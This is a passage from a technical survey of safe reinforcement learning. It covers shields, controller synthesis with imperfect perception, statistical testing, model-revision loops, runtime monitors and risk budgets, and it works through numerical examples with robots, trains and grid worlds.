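Those two works analyse a system with a given controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) searches for a controller that suits the perception network's error rates. Each state of its model contains both the true situation and the network's reading of it. The true situation determines what happens next, but the controller's choice may depend only on the reading.

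Their main example is a robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network classifies the robot as on a collision course or clear, and the controller decides whether to wait or proceed. The constraint is P≥0.9 [ ¬collision U done ]. A second check records whether the network is confident, meaning that it gives its answer a probability of at least 0.8 after calibration. The counts on 49,000 test cases were:

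| True situation | Confident "collision" | Confident "clear" | Unsure "collision" | Unsure "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on a collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| not on a collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

In the model, another agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and in that case the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. After a wait, everything starts afresh. These numbers are enough to compare some simple controllers by hand:

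| Controller | Probability of collision before the next waypoint | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| never waits | 0.20 | 0 |
| waits after any "collision" reading | 0.028 | 0.46 |
| proceeds only after a confident "clear" | 0.012 | 0.81 |
| waits exactly when necessary (perfect readings) | 0 | 0.25 |

Using the confidence check more than halves the risk of the second controller but makes it wait more. Calinescu and colleagues let the controller wait with some probability after each kind of reading, varied these probabilities in steps of 0.1, and used PRISM to check every combination. Controllers with two such checks offered better trade-offs between safety and travel time than those with one or none, but all did worse than a controller with perfect readings.

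They also prove that an extra check never makes the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because the test data show that it is wrong and the controller can do the opposite. Another of their theorems shows that if no controller can meet the constraint with perfect readings, none can with imperfect readings, so the designer can try the simpler model first.

In this experiment, a designer who ignored the network's errors would have been too cautious, rather than ending up with unsafe controllers. The network was right in 91% of cases on a collision course but in only 78% of the others, so it raised many false alarms. A designer who believed every alarm would have thought the journey more dangerous than it was and rejected most of the available trade-offs, since only two appeared to meet the limit of 0.9.

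The guarantee holds only if the test data represent what the robot will meet in operation. The model also assumes that each reading is independent of the others, given the true situation. If the network always misses agents that approach from behind a certain pillar, a robot that passes the pillar on every journey faces a much higher risk than the table suggests. Training can cause the same problem if it takes the robot to places that were rare in the test data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses such changes with a monitor that tracks the perception network over a window of time. It also uses a redundant set-up that separates repairs from prediction, so that the robot can keep running.

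### Shielding every state the agent may be in

A shield can also do without error rates and keep track of all the states that are consistent with what the agent has done and observed. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, start from a set B of possible states. After action a and a new observation, the next set contains every state s′ for which

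- some state s in B has P(s, a, s′) > 0, and
- the observation is possible in s′.

Suppose the robot knows it is in hall A, but not whether it is just below the doorway to room A or two steps to one side. The shield blocks the step north because it would lead into the forbidden room from one of the two positions. A step south is safe from both, and the robot may be able to tell where it is from the next observation.

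An agent that can't tell which of several states it is in needs an action that is safe in all of them. If the only safe move is west from one position and east from the other, an agent that can't tell them apart has no move that is safe in both. The program that builds the shield therefore works backwards over sets of states, where the classical method uses single states. It marks any set with no shared safe action as lost and blocks earlier actions that might lead to it.

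The designer needs only a conservative model without probabilities to rule out bad states, as for the classical shield. Carr and colleagues also cover the requirement of reaching a goal with probability 1, which needs an exact list of possible transitions. The shield then keeps the agent away from dead ends, and an agent that keeps trying every permitted action eventually reaches the goal, though the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

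The shield was tested on six grid tasks in which the agent had limited vision, noisy readings or an uncertain starting position. The table gives the average number of violations per task for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes. An episode could have at most one violation.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
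| shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the set of possible states without a shield helped it learn faster but didn't keep it safe. The shield often sped up learning too. In a maze with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, but with the shield it reached the exit after about 47. In another task, where the agent had to get past a faster robot, an agent moving at random reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with the shield and 1% without it.

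The sets can become very numerous in larger tasks. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the computation manageable by using sub-shields that cap the size of each set.

This method works well when observations are vague but true, such as "there is a wall to the north". It works poorly when a sensor is occasionally wrong in an arbitrary way. If any reading is possible anywhere, even with probability 0.001, no reading rules out a state. The set of possible positions then grows until, for almost every direction, it includes a position with a forbidden doorway on that side, so the shield blocks nearly every move.

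A compromise is to leave out the unlikely states. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) estimates a set for each reading that contains the true state with high confidence, then trains a controller that provably copes with every state in the set. The paper tests this in simulation, including on a car that keeps its lane using a camera. The total risk must then include the probability that the true state lies outside the set. At 0.001 per step, this adds up to 0.02 over 20 steps, the same as for the doorway.

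### Weighing actions by their probability of safety

Instead of permitting or blocking an action outright, a shield can make it less likely the more dangerous it looks. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a neural network that turns sensor readings into probabilities for facts such as "there is an obstacle ahead". A set of logical rules then gives the probability that each action is safe, and the shield adjusts the agent's policy π accordingly:

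π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) · π(a′ | s)

The sum runs over all actions a′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In their example, a car detects an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the agent accelerates half the time and its other actions are completely safe, its next action is safe with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22, which raises the probability of a safe action to 0.84.

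Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is never less safe than the original, according to the safety model. But the formula sets no limit, so an agent that has learned to accelerate 99% of the time would still do so about 97% of the time under the shield. They therefore add a penalty to the training objective, −log of the probability that the adjusted policy acts safely, with a weight the designer chooses. In their experiments, combining the shield with this penalty produced safer and more rewarding policies than other shielding methods. Their proof that the method converges to an optimal policy assumes perfect safety information, so it doesn't cover noisy sensors.

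The method also depends on the perception network's probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues warn that a network's raw probabilities are usually poor estimates and need calibration. If glare makes the network assign probability 0.99 to a clear road, the shield will hardly interfere. The program also treats separate facts as independent unless the designer writes a rule that links them. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle 1% of the time would both miss it 0.01% of the time if they failed independently, but 1% of the time if they always failed together because the same glare blinded both.

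The safety model in this example covers only one step ahead, which is not enough for a car that has to start braking long before a cliff. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that the rules can cover several steps, but that writing them exactly may be cumbersome.

### Options that fail or end in the wrong place

The abstract model can also be wrong about what an action does even when the robot reads its state correctly, as with the locked door described earlier. An option that ends in the wrong place can do more damage than its frequency suggests, because it may take the robot to a state the proof doesn't cover.

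Suppose the robot skids into room A on one mission in 50 as it goes from hall A to hall B under policy A, and the designer didn't know the floor was slippery there. The robot picks up flag A and returns to the hall. Its state is now "in hall A with flags A and D", which policy A never reaches in the abstract model, so the random search could have assigned any option to it. If that option is "go to room A", the filter closes the other doorways, and the robot can only stay in the hall or pass the camera again. It never reaches the goal on those missions, so its overall probability drops from 0.90 to 0.88. If the designer had chosen "go to hall B" for that state, and sensible options for the ones after it, the skid would have lowered the probability by only about 0.002.

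In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) call an action in an abstract model realizable if some low-level policy can reproduce it from every point where the agent might enter the current abstract state. The policy must leave for each next abstract state with nearly the probability the model gives, and collect nearly the reward it predicts along the way. Both quantities are discounted, so a slow exit counts for less than a quick one.

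In one example, an agent can enter a room at either of two points, one 11 steps from the exit and the other 21. With a discount factor of 0.95, reaching the exit is worth 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 from the first point and 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34 from the second. The abstract model gives 0.6 for this exit, and the permitted shortfall is 0.09, so the value from each entry point must be at least 0.51. Only the first meets this requirement, so the abstract action isn't realizable. The designer has to lower the figure in the model or split the room into smaller abstract states.

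Their abstract models may also take the previous abstract state into account, which the York model's single average for hall B does not.

To learn the low-level behaviour, Cipollone and colleagues turn the model's exit probabilities into constraints, and the learner collects as much reward as it can within them. In the guarded building, the figure for the hidden strip would become a requirement. The robot would have to enter room B with probability at least 0.95 on each attempt, so it would have to find the hidden strip. If it couldn't, the designer would know which option had failed before sending the robot on a whole mission.

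In the building, this would require undiscounted probabilities, because a low discounted value can mean that the robot was caught or that it took a long route. The main theorem of Cipollone and colleagues also bounds the loss of reward, not the probability of a violation, and the bound grows with the number of abstract states and the length of the task. Their algorithm can correct rewards in the abstract model that turn out to be too high, but it can't change the state mapping. If the designer has merged states that should be separate, someone has to notice the failed option and redraw the model by hand.

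## Testing the learned policy, revising the model and totalling the risk

A designer can look for all these errors at once by running the trained agent and counting violations. This tests the policy the agent learned, including any errors from unfinished learning, and doesn't need an abstract model. However, it takes many episodes.

### What clean episodes show

Let p be the probability that an episode ends in a violation, independently of the other episodes. The probability of n episodes in a row without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05. For large n it is about

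ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, the probability of a violation in an episode, is 0.0003. If p were higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. A limit of one in a million takes about three million clean episodes. One violation in n test episodes raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

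A policy has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of a clean run. The chance that all 10,000 episodes are clean is only 37% if the true p is 0.0001, a third of the limit, and 74% if it is 0.00003.

The rule applies to a fixed policy, so the agent must not keep learning or exploring during the test. The test episodes must also resemble the ones the agent will meet in operation.

### Testing in a simulator

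At ten minutes each, three million missions would take one robot 57 years, so designers do most of their testing in a simulator. A clean run there limits the probability of a violation in the simulated task, but the real task may differ. With an error of 0.0001 per step and 100 steps, the side-by-side bound from the section on abstraction error adds 0.01 to the risk. This is more than 30 times the limit of 0.0003 from 10,000 clean episodes, and more simulated episodes would not reduce the added 0.01.

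The simulator can also contain the same mistake as the abstract model. In the York experiments, both used the same camera probabilities. The measured success rate of 0.90 for policy A therefore confirms that the abstraction and the learning worked, but it couldn't have revealed a wrong camera probability. If the real cameras in hall B detected the robot in the hidden strip 10% of the time instead of 5%, PRISM and the simulated missions would still both give 0.90, but the real robot would reach the goal with probability 0.81.

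There are too few real missions to expose rare faults, but they can reveal large errors in the simulator. About 300 missions without a violation give a statistical upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of a violation per mission, whatever its cause.

### Bayesian checking

The York constraint allows one mission in four to fail, so the designer of the guarded building has to estimate a success rate instead of waiting for a run without failures. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) presents a method for this called PSyCo. The designer specifies a required probability of satisfying the safety rule and a required confidence that the policy achieves that probability.

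The program starts by treating every value of the true probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s episodes that satisfy the rule and v that violate it, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution. The confidence c is the share of this distribution that lies above the required probability. The program recalculates c after each episode. It accepts the policy once c reaches the required confidence, and rejects it once 1 − c does.

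If all n episodes satisfy the rule, the confidence c is 1 − qⁿ⁺¹, where q is the required probability. For a required probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.98, 37 episodes that all satisfy the rule are enough. The next table shows the method applied to P≥0.75 [ F goal ] at the same confidence, assuming that the observed share of successful missions stays at its true value throughout the test.

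| Robot | True probability of reaching the goal | Approximate missions needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy A, hidden strips | 0.90 | 40 | accept |
| policy B, hidden strips | 0.81 | 170 | accept |
| policy C, hidden strips | 0.78 | 800 | accept |
| policy A, direct view | 0.72 | 1,100 | reject |

Belzner and Wirsing intend the required confidence to limit the rate of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but the stopping rule doesn't do this for every policy. With the earlier requirement of 0.9, if the first episode is a violation, c is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and the program rejects the policy immediately. A policy that satisfies the rule 95% of the time meets the requirement, yet in 5% of tests the program rejects it after the first episode, which is already above the intended 2%. The confidence of 0.98 is correct on average over policies whose true probabilities of satisfying the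 rule are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A designer who wants to protect good policies can set a minimum number of episodes before the first decision.

The same calculation can guide the learning. The first section showed that a fixed penalty for violations may have no size that works. Belzner and Wirsing's learner adjusts the balance as it goes. It gives the reward a weight of

λ = max(0, c − c_req) / (1 − c_req)

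and the violations a weight of 1 − λ, where c_req is the required confidence. With c_req = 0.98, a confidence of 0.97 makes λ zero, so the learner works only on reducing violations. At a confidence of 0.99, λ is 0.5. The learner itself is an evolutionary strategy: it makes 20 slightly altered copies of a neural network, runs each for one episode, and moves the network towards the copies that did best.

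In one experiment, the agent had to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible without exceeding a set number of collisions with it. The required probability of staying within this limit was 0.85, and the share of episodes that did so settled just above that. A version that used the observed share of safe episodes in place of the confidence was more cautious than necessary and earned less reward. In a second experiment, the agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid with a moving obstacle. It easily exceeded the required probability of 0.9 because the quickest route also left the least time for collisions.

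A learner that uses up nearly all the permitted violations produces policies that only just meet the requirement, and these take the longest to verify. In the particle task, Belzner and Wirsing found that training could still produce policies that broke the requirement. They also warn that the confidence calculated during training is based on episodes from many successive policies. They therefore paused training every 1,000 episodes and tested the current policy separately on up to 1,000 further episodes.

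### The York revision loop

A failed test shows that something is wrong but not what. Mason's thesis adds a loop that corrects the abstract model:

1. Search the abstract model for policies that satisfy the constraints, and choose one.
2. Train the agent with the filter for that policy.
3. Test the trained agent.
4. If it fails, correct the model's transition probabilities and rewards, and go back to step 1.

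The loop ends when an agent passes the test or time runs out. To correct the model, the agent can carry out each option many times and keep a running average of where it ends up and what reward it receives. The designer can also use information from other sources.

Suppose the robot visits room B under policy A, and the camera there detects it in 15% of crossings instead of the 5% assumed in the model. With the corrected figure, PRISM computes a probability of 0.72 for that route, so the search drops it and can choose room C instead.

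Mason takes a failed test to mean that the model is incomplete or inaccurate, but unfinished learning can produce the same result. The 15% might come from a better camera than the designer expected, or from a robot that has not yet learned to avoid crossing in direct view. The corrected model describes this robot's behaviour in both cases, but in the second the designer gives up a doorway that longer training would have made safe enough.

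After a revision, the agent can reuse some of what it has learned. If the new abstract policy makes the same move from an abstract state as an earlier policy did, the program copies the Q-values for all the low-level states in that abstract state. This cut the average training time from 204 to 180 seconds in the building and from 156 to 141 seconds in the hand-washing task.

### Results with deliberately wrong models

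Mason tested the loop 30 times on each task. For these experiments, he changed the building so that every pair of neighbouring locations had a doorway and any doorway could have a camera. In each experiment, up to four transition probabilities in the abstract model and up to two of the flag values were wrong.

| Outcome | Guarded building | Hand-washing |
|---|---|---|
| safe after one revision | 16 | 30 |
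| safe after two revisions | 7 | 0 |
| safe after three revisions | 3 | 0 |
| no safe abstract policy found | 4 | 0 |

The building model needed more revisions because the filter kept the robot out of some rooms, and training revealed the model's errors about those rooms only when a later policy sent the robot in. In the hand-washing task, the limits never kept the system away from any stage, so one round of training exposed all the errors that mattered.

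The loop succeeded in all 26 cases where the search found a safe abstract policy, but at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 0.11. The model's errors were also of a convenient kind, since its list of states was right and only its numbers were wrong.

The loop corrects a model that understates a doorway's danger more readily than one that overstates it. When the danger is understated, the search may choose a route through the doorway, and the robot then collects data that reveal the mistake. When it is overstated, no verified policy uses the doorway, so the robot never collects those data. For example, Mason's code assigns a capture probability of 1 to a doorway that the designer only suspects. If the doorway turns out to be open and unguarded, the robot will keep avoiding it until the designer learns this some other way. The robot collects fewer flags as a result, but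 avoiding the doorway doesn't endanger it.

Repeated testing also gives unsafe policies more chances to pass. A loop with three revisions includes four tests. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as 20%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the designer can allow only 1.25% per test, which raises the limit after n clean episodes from 3/n to about 4.4/n.

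The loop has two more serious limits. It can change the probabilities and rewards of states already in the model, but it can't add a state that nobody foresaw. Mason leaves adding states to the modeller, because a new state may require restructuring the whole model. The loop also finds a fault only after the agent has learned and run an unsafe policy. In the 26 successful building experiments, the robot learned 39 policies that failed the test. Each failure takes up a few minutes in a simulator, but in a real building such failures would mean losing robots.

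Mason sketched a version for use during operation but did not evaluate it. PRISM would recheck the abstract policy before each action, using the latest model and requirements. If the policy no longer passed, a switch would hand control to a simple backup controller while the agent learned a new policy in the background. The hand-washing system's backup would call the caregiver. The robot's backup would send it to the goal from room D or either hall, where no camera is in the way, and otherwise keep it where it is.

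### Monitors that check the model

A faster way to find a wrong model is to compare each observed step with what the model allows. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method by Fulton and Platzer from 2018 that uses two monitors. One checks that the proof covers the agent's chosen action, and the other checks that the real system then behaves as the model predicts.

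A train that has to stop before a point e on the track makes a good example of the kind of proof involved. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use it to introduce their own work. A train at position x with speed v, braking at rate B, can stop in time if

x + v² / 2B ≤ e

The controller may always brake, and it may accelerate only if the train could still stop after one more control cycle of acceleration. The proof covers every sequence of such choices, so a learning agent can choose freely among the permitted actions.

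Even a prompt alarm prevents a violation only if the agent still has room to act on it. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 200 metres to stop. If wet rails reduce the braking rate to 0.8 m/s², it needs 250. The second monitor can raise an alarm after one second of braking, when the speed is 19.2 m/s instead of the predicted 19. But if the train began to brake 200 metres before e, it will still overrun e by 50 metres.

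A single step often gives no evidence that a probabilistic model is wrong. The guards may capture the robot on its first crossing even when the camera figures are right. A monitor needs about 50 crossings to tell a detection probability of 0.15 from the expected 0.05, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and nearly an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If the probability is 0.15, seven or eight of those crossings would end in capture. But a monitor can detect a move that the model rules out as soon as it happens. If the robot skids into room A on its way to hall B, the monitor can switch to the backup controller at that step.

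### Shields rebuilt during learning

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), the program revises the model's states as well as its probabilities. The agent starts without a model, and its first shield blocks nothing. After every 1,000 episodes, the program uses automata learning to produce a new abstract model from all the recorded runs, then builds a new shield from that model. The designer supplies only the safety rule and the labels, which in the experiments gave the type of terrain and the directions of any neighbouring pits.

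The program also needs a rule for actions that the agent hasn't yet tried in a given abstract state. During training, it treats such an action as leaving the agent's safety unchanged, because otherwise the shield would block all exploration. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose treating untried actions as leading to a violation.

They tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds, with 30 training runs of 30,000 episodes in each. The results depended on the shape and size of the grid:

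- In the larger zigzag grids, where the direct route runs beside pits, agents with a shield reached the goal sooner and fell in less often. In the two largest, agents without a shield never learned to reach the goal consistently.
- In the largest grid with walls, agents with a shield learned a reliable route after about 18,000 episodes. Agents without one had not done so after 30,000.
- In the grids with slippery short cuts, the shield made hardly any difference, because the agents found safe routes without help.

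In the smallest grids with walls, the learned model had more states than the grid, and the shield helped little. It helped most where the learned model was much smaller than the grid.

The drawback is that the agent has to fall into pits before the program can learn where the danger is. In the first episodes on the zigzag grids, the agents fell in almost every time. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore can't enforce absolute safety. It suits training in a simulator, or a task where early violations do little harm.

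Unlike the York loop, the method can discover a distinction between states that nobody wrote down. But it still relies on the designer's labels. If the labels left out the pits beside the agent, two tiles with the same terrain would look alike to the program, which could distinguish them only by how the agent had reached them.

### Proofs with unknown quantities

Feng and colleagues take the opposite approach, starting with a cautious shield that relaxes as the agent learns about its surroundings. An expert writes the model with some quantities left unknown and proves the controller safe for any values within stated bounds. While the agent runs, a program tightens the bounds using measurements. The proof already covers the tighter bounds, so nobody has to repeat it.

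In one version of the train example, the driver commands an acceleration u but the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. For simplicity, suppose θ is 1 and the expert knows only that φ is at most 0.5 m/s². When the driver commands full braking at 1 m/s², the train is guaranteed to slow at only 0.5 m/s², so the shield has to make a train travelling at 20 m/s start braking 400 metres before e.

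The train then measures its own acceleration n times. If the measurement noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the upper bound

average measured disturbance + z · σ / √n

holds except with probability ε, where z depends on ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. With σ = 0.1, 100 measurements and an average of zero, the new upper bound on φ is 0.056. The shield can then count on a braking rate of 0.944, and the required distance falls to 212 metres.

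Each such update could be wrong, so the program deducts its ε from a safety budget. This budget covers conclusions drawn from noisy data, unlike the violation budget in the section on shields, which covered risky actions. A budget of one in a million allows 100 updates at 10⁻⁸ each. Each margin is then only about 18% wider than if a single update used the whole budget, because z grows slowly as ε shrinks. When the budget runs out, the program stops updating and the train continues with the bounds it has. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run, however long, is safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget.

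The proof requires the program to decide which measurements to use, and how much to deduct from the budget, before it has access to their values. If it took ten measurements, kept the most favourable one and deducted only 1%, the resulting bound could be wrong almost 10% of the time. The program also must not use the same measurement in two control cycles.

This method doesn't need to learn from violations, but it requires more work from the designer than the shields of Tappler and colleagues. The expert has to know the form of the equations, and some of the proofs may need manual work. The real system must also fit the model, including its assumptions about noise. If the brakes fade as they heat up, θ is no longer constant, and bounds based on measurements from cold brakes may fail.

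### Adding up the risk

The allowances from the various methods can be added together. The following figures are for a hypothetical robot whose only safety rule is to avoid capture.

| Source | Upper limit for one mission |
|---|---|
| capture in the verified abstract model | 0.03 |
| abstraction error | 0.01 |
| misread states | 0.01 |
| confidence intervals that miss a true probability | 0.01 |
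| total | 0.06 |

The designer can add these numbers because a capture can happen only if at least one of four conditions fails. When the model and the robot run side by side, as in the section on abstraction error, the robot avoids capture if the model's run avoids capture, the robot's run matches the model's, the robot reads its state correctly and the intervals are right. By the union bound, the probability of capture is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each condition fails.

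The failures may depend on one another. A dirty lens might cause the robot to misread its position and also make it drift from the model's predictions. The total counts missions with both problems twice, so it can be too high but never too low. If the four failures were independent, the probability of at least one would be 0.0588. If the three smaller ones happened only on missions where the model's run also ended in capture, that probability would be 0.03.

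The last line of the table differs from the others because the intervals are either right or wrong for as long as the designer uses them, whereas each mission brings a new chance of a misread state or a capture. Over 100 missions, the designer should expect at most five captures if the intervals are right, but the number could be far higher if they are wrong.

This also separates the total risk from the residual risk defined in the first section. Suppose the owners accept a 0.05 probability of capture. The first three lines show that the robot stays within that limit if the intervals are right. It can exceed the limit only if the intervals are wrong, so the residual risk is at most 0.01, although the probability of capture on a mission may be as high as 0.06. If the owners set the limit at 0.04 instead, these figures no longer show that the robot complies, and the designer has to find an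 abstract policy with a verified risk of 0.02 or less.

### Unfinished learning

The table does not include the risk that the robot learned badly. The convergence theorem for Q-learning does not limit the shortfall after a finite training run, and assuming a small shortfall would be risky because crossing in direct view under policy A adds 0.18 to the probability of capture.

The designer can instead calculate the first line from a pessimistic model that combines the direct-view camera figures with the largest number of crossings the filter or shield permits. That line then covers anything the agent might do within its limits.

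The designer can instead test the finished policy on the real task. This measures the risk from all sources together, so the result replaces the table's total and the designer doesn't have to add a line for learning. But the test comes too late to protect the robot during training, and the designer has to repeat it whenever the policy changes.

### Hazards nobody foresaw

The sum also leaves out anything missing from the designer's description of the task. Suppose the building's owners start locking the door between hall A and room D at night, and the model has no state for a locked door. The designer can't calculate the probability of an event nobody has thought of, and the four lines in the table all depend on the given list of states and possible events. Adding 0.01 for "other hazards" would make the table look complete, but no calculation would support the number.

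Tests on the real task cover unforeseen hazards only if those hazards occur during the tests. Daytime missions, for example, would never reveal a door that the owners lock only at night. If the total risk of 0.06 is right, 100 real missions have less than a 2% chance of producing 12 or more captures, so a designer who counts that many should look for a missing hazard.

Safety standards for machinery use "residual risk" more broadly, for the risk that remains once all protective measures are in place. That includes the locked door, even though nobody can quantify its risk, and the captures that the owners have agreed to accept. The standards also define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A probability of 0.06 per mission may be tolerable if the guards return the robot the next morning, but not if each failure could injure a person.
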